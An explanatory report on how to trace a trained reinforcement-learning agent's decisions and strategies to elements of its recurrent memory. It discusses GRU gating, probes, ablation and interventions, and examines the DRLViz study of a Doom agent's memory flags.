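# Tracing a Trained Agent's Decisions and Strategies to Elements of Its Memory

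## How a trained agent remembers, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts over many attempts to collect a higher total. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in the agent's situation and gives an action or a probability for each available action. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network with no hand-written rules.

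Many agents see only part of their environment at any moment, a condition known as partial observability, so they need some record of what they saw earlier. This record is usually a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which the network updates at every step and carries forward. Researchers have asked whether particular parts of that vector produce particular behaviour, for example, whether one number makes the agent turn toward an item or take the shorter of two routes.

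This report's running example is a maze task from *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019). The agent sees only what lies in front of it and must pick up items in a fixed order. It earns 0.5 for each correct item, loses 0.25 for a wrong one, which also ends the attempt, and loses 0.0001 for every step. If it must collect armour and then a health pack but comes upon the health pack first, it has to leave the pack, find the armour, and return to an item it can no longer see. An agent with no memory of where the pack was could still manage this by searching the maze again, so a quick return is better evidence of memory than success alone.

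These tasks are hard for trained agents. In the largest mazes, on layouts it had not seen in training, the baseline agent of Beeching and colleagues scored 79.8 when it only had to find the exit and 52.9 when it had to find an object and then return to its starting point. The gap may be partly because the longer task had the same time limit. Still, an agent that remembered the route well should find the second leg easier than the first.

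### The recurrent update

A network that carries a hidden state forward is a recurrent network. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its two operations as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

yₜ = R(hₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ is the hidden state, f is the update, and R is the readout, which turns the hidden state into action probabilities or into an estimate of how good each action is. At each step the network combines the new observation with the old hidden state to form a new hidden state, which it uses to choose an action and then passes to the next step. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies a Doom-playing agent in which hₜ has 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the readout gives probabilities for five movements.

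Suppose the agent stands in the same corridor on two occasions with exactly the same view, once after passing the health pack on its left and once after passing it on its right. If its action probabilities differ, the difference must have come through hₜ₋₁, because nothing else carries information about the past. The hidden state therefore holds the agent's memory, but it also holds information about the current image, which reaches the readout only through hₜ. An element of hₜ that rises whenever the pack is in view may reflect only the current image.

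### How a gate holds a value

A simple recurrent network recomputes every number in its hidden state at each step, and old information tends to wash out. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a unit that can leave a number alone, which now goes by the name gated recurrent unit, or GRU. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give, it has four lines:

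zₜ = σ(A oₜ + B hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(C oₜ + D hₜ₋₁)

ĥₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ ĥₜ

The capital letters are tables of weights learned in training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

- zₜ is the update gate, with one value for each coordinate of the hidden state.
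- rₜ is the reset gate. It controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the proposal for the new one; near 0, the proposal depends on the current observation alone.
- ĥₜ is that proposal, the candidate.
- The last line moves each coordinate from its old value toward its candidate, by the fraction zₜ. A gate near 0 keeps the old value and a gate near 1 replaces it. (Cho and colleagues write the gate the other way round, which is a regular source of confusion.)

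Take one coordinate of the maze agent's hidden state, starting at 0. The health pack comes into view, the update gate opens to 0.95, and the candidate is 0.9. The new value is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Then the pack drops out of view. Suppose, to keep the sum easy, that the candidate for this coordinate is 0 from then on. Each further step multiplies the stored value by 1 − z, and what survives depends heavily on how nearly shut the gate is:

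| Update gate once the pack is out of view | Value after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.773 | 0.517 | 0.313 |
| 0.001 | 0.846 | 0.813 | 0.774 |

With the gate at 0.001, the coordinate is still 0.774 a hundred steps later. If the agent then collects the pack, and the gate opens to 0.95 with a candidate of −0.8, the value drops to about −0.72 in a single step. The coordinate has worked as a switch that turned on when the pack appeared and off when the agent collected it. This requires fairly extreme weights, because a gate of 0.001 needs a sum of about −6.9 inside σ and a gate of 0.95 needs about +2.9, so the sight of the pack has to shift that sum by nearly ten. Training can produce such weights, but it may not.

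A coordinate can also hold a value without a nearly shut gate. Wang and colleagues construct a tiny GRU with two coordinates and every gate fixed at one half. The first coordinate averages its old value with the new input, so it loses half of what it held at each step. The second feeds back on itself, going from w to ½w + ½tanh(2w), so from any positive start it settles at about 0.96 and stays there. The gates alone therefore don't show what a coordinate remembers, since these two have identical gates and only the first forgets within a few steps.

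The long short-term memory unit, or LSTM, is older than the GRU and keeps a second vector, the cell state, beside the hidden state. It has separate gates for forgetting old content, adding new content and exposing the result to the rest of the network. A GRU has only the hidden state, which is fully exposed, and a single update gate controls both how much to forget and how much to add.

### Elements, channels and directions

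A memory element is one coordinate of the hidden state, like the switch in the example. Papers also call it a unit, a neuron or a dimension.

A hidden state has channels only if it is laid out as a grid. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. The agent's memory has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one number for each square of the board. On the 10 × 10 boards the agent was trained on, one channel is therefore a hundred elements. The network applies the same weights at every square, so those hundred numbers are values of a single learned feature at a hundred places. A finding about one channel is much less fine-grained than a finding about one element, and the two should not count as the same kind of result.

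A direction is a weighted combination of many elements, treated as one quantity. A single element is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. To see why the difference matters, suppose two elements store two facts between them: a is +1 if the agent has seen the health pack and −1 if it has not, and b is +1 or −1 according to whether it has collected the armour. Let

h₁ = 0.4a + 0.4b

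h₂ = 0.4a − 0.4b

An analyst who looks only at h₁ can't distinguish two opposite situations, because h₁ is 0 both when the agent has seen the pack but lacks the armour and when it has the armour but has never seen the pack. But h₁ + h₂ equals 0.8a in every case, and the readout can use that sum as easily as a single element. The memory therefore holds both facts perfectly, although neither element represents either fact on its own.

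### Why a single element might mean something, and why it might not

In some networks the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating every vector and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights changes all the coordinates but leaves the network's behavior identical, so it is pointless to ask what any one coordinate means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network has a "privileged basis" when something in its design breaks this symmetry, such as a function that acts on each coordinate separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives tanh as an example of such a function.

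In a GRU, σ, tanh and the multiplication by gates each break the symmetry, because they act on each coordinate separately. In the mixed storage of a and b above, both elements carry both facts. When the agent collects the armour, b has to change and a has to stay the same, so both gates must open, and the candidates must reproduce a correctly while changing b. If each fact had its own element, one gate could open while the other stayed shut. Gating therefore makes it advantageous to store each fact in its own element, especially when the facts change at different times. Cho and colleagues similarly argued that, because each unit has its own gates, each will learn to capture dependencies over its own time scale.

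The argument gives a reason but is far from a guarantee. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for the question to make sense, and they also describe an opposing pressure called superposition. A network with more facts to store than coordinates can place them along overlapping directions, which causes some interference. In one of their small test networks, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

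The evidence for GRUs points both ways, and it comes from a task with no agent. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of different sizes to read a sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. In a network with 1,024 elements, the gates shut sharply and different groups of elements froze at different moments, each keeping the symbol from its own position. When they replaced the part of the memory belonging to one position with its value from another sequence, the output changed as predicted almost every time. The same replacement never worked in networks with 64 elements. There the gates closed gradually and all together, so each symbol was stored in the same elements as the last, at a smaller scale, and no single element or direction belonged to one position. An intervention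 based on this layered scheme succeeded 87 percent of the time.

The position-by-position replacement worked about 1 percent of the time with 128 elements, the same size as the Doom agent's memory. I would not conclude much from the matching size, because how crowded a memory is depends on how much the task requires it to hold.

Good recall is not evidence that the individual elements of an agent's memory have learned meanings. The most direct evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave agents a GRU with random weights and trained only the layers around it. In a test where the agent sees a one-bit cue at the start and must report it at the end, the untrained GRU matched the trained one, with perfect recall across 128 steps. On a broader set of memory tasks, it reached 88.7 percent of the trained GRU's score. The later layers could find the cue even though training had not shaped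 the GRU's elements to represent anything. Trained memories may well be more orderly, but this has to be shown for the agent in question.

### Local decisions, strategies and the question

A local decision is a choice of the next action or the next few, such as turning toward a health pack in view. A strategy is a pattern across many actions, such as fetching the armour before the health pack or choosing a route that covers both without doubling back. One memory can support both, as in the Sokoban agent, where Taufeeque and colleagues found some channels that represent only the next move and others that represent moves many steps away.

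Strategies are harder to trace to memory than single decisions, partly because an agent can display a strategy without storing it. Suppose one memory element records whether the agent has the armour, and the rest of the network steers the agent toward whichever item is due next. The agent will collect everything in the right order, and the element contributes to that order, but it stores only one fact about the past and no plan. An efficient route may likewise come from a stored path or from a habit, such as never turning back into a corridor the agent has just left.

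Developers have practical reasons to make these distinctions. An agent that walks away from the health pack may never have recognised it, or may have recognised it and then lost it from memory. The two faults look the same in a video of the episode but need different repairs. Jaunet and colleagues point to agents outside games, where a developer would need to know which input led to a decision to brake, and that input may have come many steps earlier. Performance scores give little help with this. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists questions they leave open, including when an agent makes a long-term decision and in what circumstances its policy might fail. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) adds how far back an agent can remember and how far ahead it plans.

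Jaunet and colleagues posed the question in the form that later work has used, whether or not it cites them. They designed DRLViz, an interactive display of an agent's memory, to help experts find the elements responsible for low-level decisions, such as moving toward a health pack in view, and "eventually higher-level strategies", such as optimising a path. By writing "eventually", they acknowledge that explaining strategies is the more ambitious goal. In both cases, finding the elements "responsible" means identifying causes, and an element can correlate perfectly with a behaviour without contributing to it.

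## What it takes to show that a memory element drives a behaviour

Evidence that a memory element causes a behaviour comes in five main kinds, and each supports a different claim. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | The most it can establish |
|---|---|
| The element varies with an event | The two went together in the recorded episodes |
| A probe decodes the event from the memory | The memory holds information about the event |
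| Ablating the element disrupts the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the element |
| Setting the element to a chosen value produces the predicted behaviour | The element can control the behaviour |
| The weights explain how the network writes and reads the element | How that control works |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, borrow similar distinctions from decades of brain research. They separate information that a network merely represents from information it uses, and whether a component matters from what it does. They don't expect every study to take the steps in order. The ranking is also loose because a probe with good controls can give stronger evidence than a careless ablation.

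### Elements that vary with an event

Suppose an analyst records an agent with 128 memory elements and marks six kinds of event, such as a health pack coming into view. Comparing every element with every kind of event gives 128 × 6 = 768 pairs. If the test for a match has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 8 pairs will match even if no element is related to any event, and plots of just those pairs can look very convincing.

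The real number is usually worse, because the 1 percent rate assumes that every time step is an independent observation. An element whose update gate stays at 0.02 keeps 98 percent of its value from one step to the next, and many events change just as slowly. For two unrelated signals whose values at neighbouring steps correlate at ρ₁ and ρ₂, n steps are worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

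independent observations. With 500 steps and both correlations at 0.98, that comes to about 10. A correlation of 0.115 would pass the 1 percent test if the 500 steps were independent, but unrelated signals this slow exceed it about 70 percent of the time. Roughly 550 of the 768 pairs would then "match".

A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, accounts for the number of pairs but not for how slowly the signals change. To account for slow change, the analyst can compare an element's values in one episode with the events of a different episode. These mismatched pairs keep the drift of both signals but lose any link specific to the episode, so they show how much correlation drift alone produces. Shuffling individual time steps would not work, because it also destroys the drift. It also helps to pick the element on one set of episodes and measure the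 match on another, since the best of 768 pairs always looks better in the data used to select it.

A match that survives all this may still be a by-product. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502 processor running video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the conclusions. The switching rates of a few transistors very closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although the five transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. In a maze, a memory element's value could likewise rise when the agent sees a health pack only because packs tend to lie near the end of the maze.

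### Probes and networks with random weights

A probe can combine all 128 elements, so it can recover a fact that no single element holds. Its success shows that the information is present, but training may not have put it there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, reported brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. The paper runs similar checks on neural networks, including one in which probes read the internal states of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted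 parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and random layers passed it along. The untrained GRU that kept a cue for 128 steps is a similar case for memory.

This comparison gives a simple test. The analyst applies the same method to B networks with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

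With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. When the network is an agent, the analyst should feed each random network the trained agent's recorded observations, because it would otherwise act differently and see different things. The analyst should also compare the best of the 768 matches in the trained agent with the best of the 768 in each random network. For a 1 percent threshold, this needs only 100 random networks, whereas correcting the threshold for 768 comparisons would need nearly 77,000.

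Even information that training put in the memory may go unused. Hu and colleagues cite a finding from human vision that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Probes for future actions need particular care. If the corridor bends left, a probe can predict a left turn three steps ahead from information about the bend, even if the agent has stored no intention to turn. The obvious control is a second probe that gets only the current observation.

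### Ablation and necessity

An element is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Ablation tests this directly, and how neatly an element responds to one thing is a poor guide to the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective the units of image classifiers were, using

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

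where μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class of image that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done. In a network for small photographs, where a "unit" was a whole feature map (the equivalent of a channel), the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less.

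*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) later pointed out that redundancy between units can make single-unit ablation misleading. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the single-unit result but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together. None of these studies tested a memory, so the safer conclusion is that a memory element that looks selective still has to pass a causal test.

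Redundancy is easy to reproduce. Suppose an agent advances whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5, and both elements currently equal 1.

| Ablation | h₁ + h₂ | Does the agent advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| h₁ set to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| h₂ set to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | No |

If either of two memory elements is enough to drive a behaviour, the behaviour disappears only when both are ablated. An analyst who ablates one element at a time will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair among 128 elements takes 8,128 ablations, which is feasible. Testing every triple takes 341,376, and a memory may spread a fact over dozens of elements, which makes testing every combination of that size infeasible.

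The same problem arises in studying brains. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Briefly silencing the relevant area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity, but the activity soon recovered, apparently with help from the other side. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended.

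The effects of ablation can also be easy to misinterpret. Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these transistors were needed for only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that such a transistor is specific to that game, because the transistors carry out simple general functions, such as addition, which the games use differently. An agent that stops fetching health packs after an ablation may similarly have lost something general, such as its sense of which way it is facing.

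The result also depends on the value that replaces the element. Suppose an element stays between 0.6 and 0.9 throughout play, so that it is almost a constant input to later layers. It carries hardly any information, but setting it to 0 shifts every sum that includes it and may leave the agent spinning on the spot. Replacing it with its average, 0.75, would do little harm. However, the switch-like element from the earlier example is near 0.86 after the agent sees the pack and near −0.72 after the agent collects it. If each happens half the time, the average is 0.07, which the element almost never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros in their image networks, where a unit's output is exactly 0 whenever it is inactive. An element of a GRU has no such "off" value. It is usually better to copy in the element's value from another real moment of play.

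In a recurrent agent, the analyst must also decide how long to ablate an element. If the health pack is still in view, the network may rewrite a zeroed element at the next step, and the ablation will appear to have no effect. Holding the element at zero prevents this, but the altered value feeds into the other 127 elements at every step, and the agent may drift into states it never normally reaches.

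### Targeted intervention, sufficiency and specificity

An element is sufficient for a behaviour if setting it to a particular value, with the rest of the memory unchanged, produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. In the redundancy example, the agent stands still when h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Setting either to 1 makes it advance, so each is sufficient, although neither is necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses an equivalent network, in which two units copy the input and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone, or both together, can reproduce the output perfectly, so testing whether a part of the network can do so by itself leaves three possible explanations. Choosing the simplest doesn't settle which single unit to pick, because the two are interchangeable. Setting each unit separately shows that both are connected to the output.

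An intervention is specific if it changes the behaviour it should change and leaves others alone. If setting a memory element makes the agent turn toward an absent health pack, the agent should still avoid walls and collect armour as before. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. Without such checks, an intervention that only disrupts the agent may be mistaken for a success, especially if the agent tends to take the predicted action when disrupted.

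A common control for this is to push the memory equally far in a random direction and check that the behaviour does not appear. With 128 elements, this control is weak. A random direction typically overlaps with any chosen one by about 1/√128, or 0.09, so the push moves the memory only about 9 percent as far along the direction that matters. A stricter control uses differences between hidden states from randomly chosen moments of play, which follow the memory's natural variation. For a claim about one element, the natural comparison is to move each of the other 127 by a similar share of its own range. If none of them works as well, and the analyst chose the element beforehand, the formula above gives p = 1/128, or 0.008.

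### When an intervention works by the wrong route

Copying a memory element's value from one moment to another can create a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose two elements store the agent's heading as a point on a circle of radius 1. At one moment they are (1, 0), and at another (0, 1). Copying the first element from the first moment into the second gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and so isn't a heading. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying single coordinates enough times will produce such states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. They call the divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

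*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already given an example of the pernicious kind. A small network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

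An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we copy the value from the second run into the first along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each increases by 2 and the result is (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had changed from 1 to 5. The intervention succeeds completely along a direction that the network does not use, because it moves half of the variation in h₁ into h₂.

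They reported the same effect in GPT-2, a language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the correct completion is "Mary". Replacing one layer's activity along a single direction, found by optimisation, cut the model's log-odds for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average, although replacing all of the layer's activity did not reduce them at all. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next weights' output, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the running total that all layers add to lost much less of its effect, which fell from 140.7 percent to 127.5 percent after the same removal.

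Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry. They argue that this check would reject even h₃, the true direction. Removing the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that copying along this remainder moves the output from 1 only to 1.8. That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Copying along the misleading direction's remainder, also left at its reduced length, moves the output to 2.6, which is better than h₃ does. If both remainders are scaled back to unit length, both reach 5. The check therefore fails in this small network either way, though not quite for the reason Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, because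 rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions.

The disagreement about GPT-2 is more important. Wu and colleagues point out that the suspect direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent in their own work on another model, and they consider this a null result. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so a large shift in the odds from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same.

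Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger more directly by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so normal behaviour was unchanged, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100 percent of the successes of directions found by optimisation relied mainly on the planted pathways, as long as the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. Distance from the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying these false successes. A better check was to hold later units within their normal ranges and measure how much of the decision survived, but it was unreliable when each value was normal and only the combination was abnormal.

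In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on one grammar task when Liu and Chen barred the search from the main natural directions. The risk therefore seems to depend heavily on how the direction was found. Setting one memory element to a value it often takes is fairly safe, since the trick in the small network needs a mixture of two elements. Optimising a direction over all 128 elements until the agent turns left is much riskier and calls for the check on later layers.

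### Reading the weights, and whether the explanation is unique

The remaining kind of evidence is an explanation of why the intervention works. For a health-pack element, the analyst would trace the weights that open its gate when the pack appears and the weights through which it raises the probability of turning. The analyst can then test new predictions. Any picture that activates the same visual features should switch the element on, even if it looks nothing like a health pack. Cutting only the weights from the element to the turning action should stop the turn without changing the stored value.

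Such an account can fit perfectly even when other accounts fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly with everything else deleted, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. Across their wider experiments, no network had only one interpretation of this kind. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

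These are toy networks, and many of the rival subnetworks may explain the behaviour equally well for the same reason as the two redundant units. Further interventions would probably eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues also allow that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour and lets people control it. For memory elements, whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. "Setting this element makes the agent turn" can be true regardless of what the rest of the network does. "This is where the agent stores the health pack" is a claim about location, so it needs evidence against other locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

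### What a claim about strategy needs in addition

Suppose an agent follows the right-hand wall. At each junction it takes the first open direction in the order right, straight on, left, back. In a maze without loops, this rule takes it down every corridor once in each direction and returns it to the start. The agent therefore passes every item without having stored the route anywhere.

Probing and ablation could easily suggest that an agent in a maze stores a plan of its route when it does not. If its memory holds its position and heading, a probe trained on that maze can predict the next ten turns, because position and heading determine them. If the agent sees only straight ahead, it may also need one memory element to record an opening it has just passed on the right. Ablating that element would disrupt the whole route, and an analyst might report that the element stores a plan.

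To support a claim about strategy, an analyst must therefore also show that the effect lasts after the cue has gone, that many later actions change coherently, and that a simple local rule does not explain these changes.

To test whether the effect lasts, the analyst should set the element once and then let the network run. Holding it at the chosen value for fifty steps does not show that the network can retain the value for that long, because the analyst is maintaining it. The cue must also be out of view, or the agent may be reacting to the current image.

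Coherence means the later actions make up the route the analyst predicted. At six junctions with two exits each, a random guess would get every turn right one time in 64. But a single changed turn puts the agent in a different corridor, which changes everything it does afterwards. A wall follower pushed into the wrong corridor will still take a long, orderly and predictable route. The control is to force the same first turn without changing the memory. If the agent then follows the same route as it did after the memory intervention, the intervention may have changed only that one local decision.

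To rule out a local rule such as wall following, the analyst can write the rule as a short program and look for junctions where the agent departs from it. A stronger test uses two moments when the agent has the same position, heading and view but is on its way to different items. If the memory determines the route, exchanging the two hidden states should make each run continue along the other's route. A wall follower would carry on as before. If the routes switch, the memory carries something that selects between them, and the analyst can exchange single elements, channels or directions to find out how little of the memory is enough to switch them. Even then, the memory may hold only the identity of the next item. To show that it stores the route itself, the analyst must change one later turn in the memory without changing the destination, and see the agent make the changed turn when it reaches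 that point.

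## A Doom agent whose memory elements look like flags

Jaunet and colleagues asked three reinforcement learning specialists to examine a Doom agent to find out whether memory elements can explain its behaviour. The agent was trained on the ordered collection task, in which it must pick up green armour, red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere (a blue orb), in that order. The walls, items and starting point change with every episode, so the agent can't memorise one layout.

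At each step, several image-processing layers reduce a small colour picture to a list of features, which feed the agent's 128-element GRU. A final layer then gives the probabilities of the five movements: left, right, forward, forward while turning left, and forward while turning right. After training, the agent always takes the most probable movement. An episode lasts at most 525 decisions. Jaunet (2022) reports in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics* that each decision covers four game frames, so this limit would match the 2,100 steps that Beeching and colleagues set for the task.

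This design limits how a memory element can affect the agent's actions. The image layers get no input from the memory, so a given view always produces the same features, whatever the agent has collected. The final layer only computes weighted sums of the memory elements. Suppose one element records which side the soul-sphere is on and another records whether the agent has the health pack. A weighted sum of the two can't express "turn toward the sphere, but only if you have the pack", so the GRU has to combine them first. An element that records a collected item would therefore guide the agent mainly by changing how the GRU responds to the next image.

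### How DRLViz displays and ranks memory elements

DRLViz draws the memory of a whole episode as a heat map, with one row for each element and one column for each step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are gray. For this agent, a full episode has 67,200 cells. The user can replay the video beside the heat map, see the agent's path on a map, and drag a timeline such as "health pack in view" over the rows to look for ones that change with it.

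Nobody can read 128 rows at once, so the tool sorts them by one of four scores, over a whole episode or a chosen interval:

| Ranking | Score of element i | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVATION | Σₜ \|hₜ,ᵢ\| | Elements that stay far from zero |
| CHANGE | Σₜ \|hₜ,ᵢ − hₜ₊₁,ᵢ\| | Elements that move a lot |
| STABLE | 1 / CHANGE | Elements that hardly move |
| SIMILAR | \|average over the episode − average over a chosen interval\| | Elements that behave differently in that interval |

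(The name SIMILAR is confusing, since it picks out elements that differ.)

Three invented elements over 525 steps illustrate how these scores apply to a flag. The first is a perfect flag, which stays at −0.8 for 300 steps and at 0.8 for the remaining 225. The second is stuck at 0.9, and the third flickers between 0.10 and 0.15.

| Element | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | SIMILAR, for the last 225 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
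| Flag | 420 | 1.6 | 0.91 |
| Stuck | 472.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flickering | 66 | 26.2 | 0.00 |

ACTIVATION and STABLE both rank the stuck element above the flag, although the stuck element carries no information. CHANGE ranks the flickering element first. SIMILAR finds the flag, but only because the analyst has already chosen the interval in which the flag is on.

None of the scores uses the agent's actions or the weights that produce them, yet Jaunet and colleagues describe the elements ranked highest by ACTIVATION as those "most involved in decisions". Jaunet argues that modern training methods, such as weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, make it very unlikely that an unused feature will have a high value, but he lists none of these methods among the agent's training settings. He also considered ranking elements by how much a small change in each would alter the chosen action's probability,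 but decided against it because he wanted to follow whole episodes and because showing both measures would make the tool harder to read. I think that ranking would have been better for identifying causes, at least for single decisions.

### What the three experts found

Each expert watched a ten-minute demonstration and then explored recorded episodes for about half an hour. Expert 1 had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz, so he had a better idea than the others of what the memory should contain.

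He selected the interval from just after the agent collected the health pack to when it collected the soul-sphere, and sorted the rows by CHANGE. Two elements were blue throughout the interval and gray for most of the rest of the episode. He called them flags, meaning elements that hold a yes-or-no fact, and suggested that they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack and so made the soul-sphere its next target.

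But both elements switched on four steps before the agent reached the pack, so they can't have been recording that event. They may respond to a health pack close ahead, or to the sight of one when the agent already has both armours. The interval also ran to the end of the episode, so any element that changed late and stayed changed would have looked much the same.

Using STABLE, Expert 2 found an element that turned on when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed on until the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. He took it to mean "has seen the health pack", because it was on regardless of what the agent had collected so far. "Has seen the health pack and still needs it" seems a better fit, since the element then turned off. This is probably the best candidate in the study for a stored fact, because the agent had to find the red armour in the meantime, presumably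 with the health pack out of view for much of the way.

Expert 3 started from a t-SNE plot, a 2D map that places similar hidden states close together. All three experts rated this view the most useful. One cluster covered the steps from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view, which he interpreted as the goal of getting the green armour. Within those steps, he found a memory element that was blue until the armour appeared, then orange for the rest of the episode. He took this element to mean "has seen the green armour".

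He then checked other episodes. The original episode had begun with the red armour in view, but in one of the others no armour was in view at the start, and the element was gray. In another, the green armour was in view from the start and the element was orange throughout. He revised his reading to "has seen an armour" of either colour. He then added that the element also records the collection of the green armour, because it stayed orange afterwards even with the red armour in view.

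| What the agent had seen | Colour of the element |
|---|---|
| No armour | Gray |
| Red armour only | Blue |
| Green armour | Orange from then on |

A simpler account of the same observations is that the element starts near zero, the red armour pushes it down, the green armour pushes it up, and after that it holds its value. It would then have three states, so it would not be a yes-or-no flag. Three episodes are too few to settle which account is right, but they show how quickly a convincing label can fail. Jaunet and colleagues published no such check across episodes for the other flags. They also report no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how many rows would match some event by chance.

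### Which items, or where they are?

The experts agreed that the agent's strategy is to pursue one item at a time, and that its memory records which items it has collected but not the positions of all the items it has seen.

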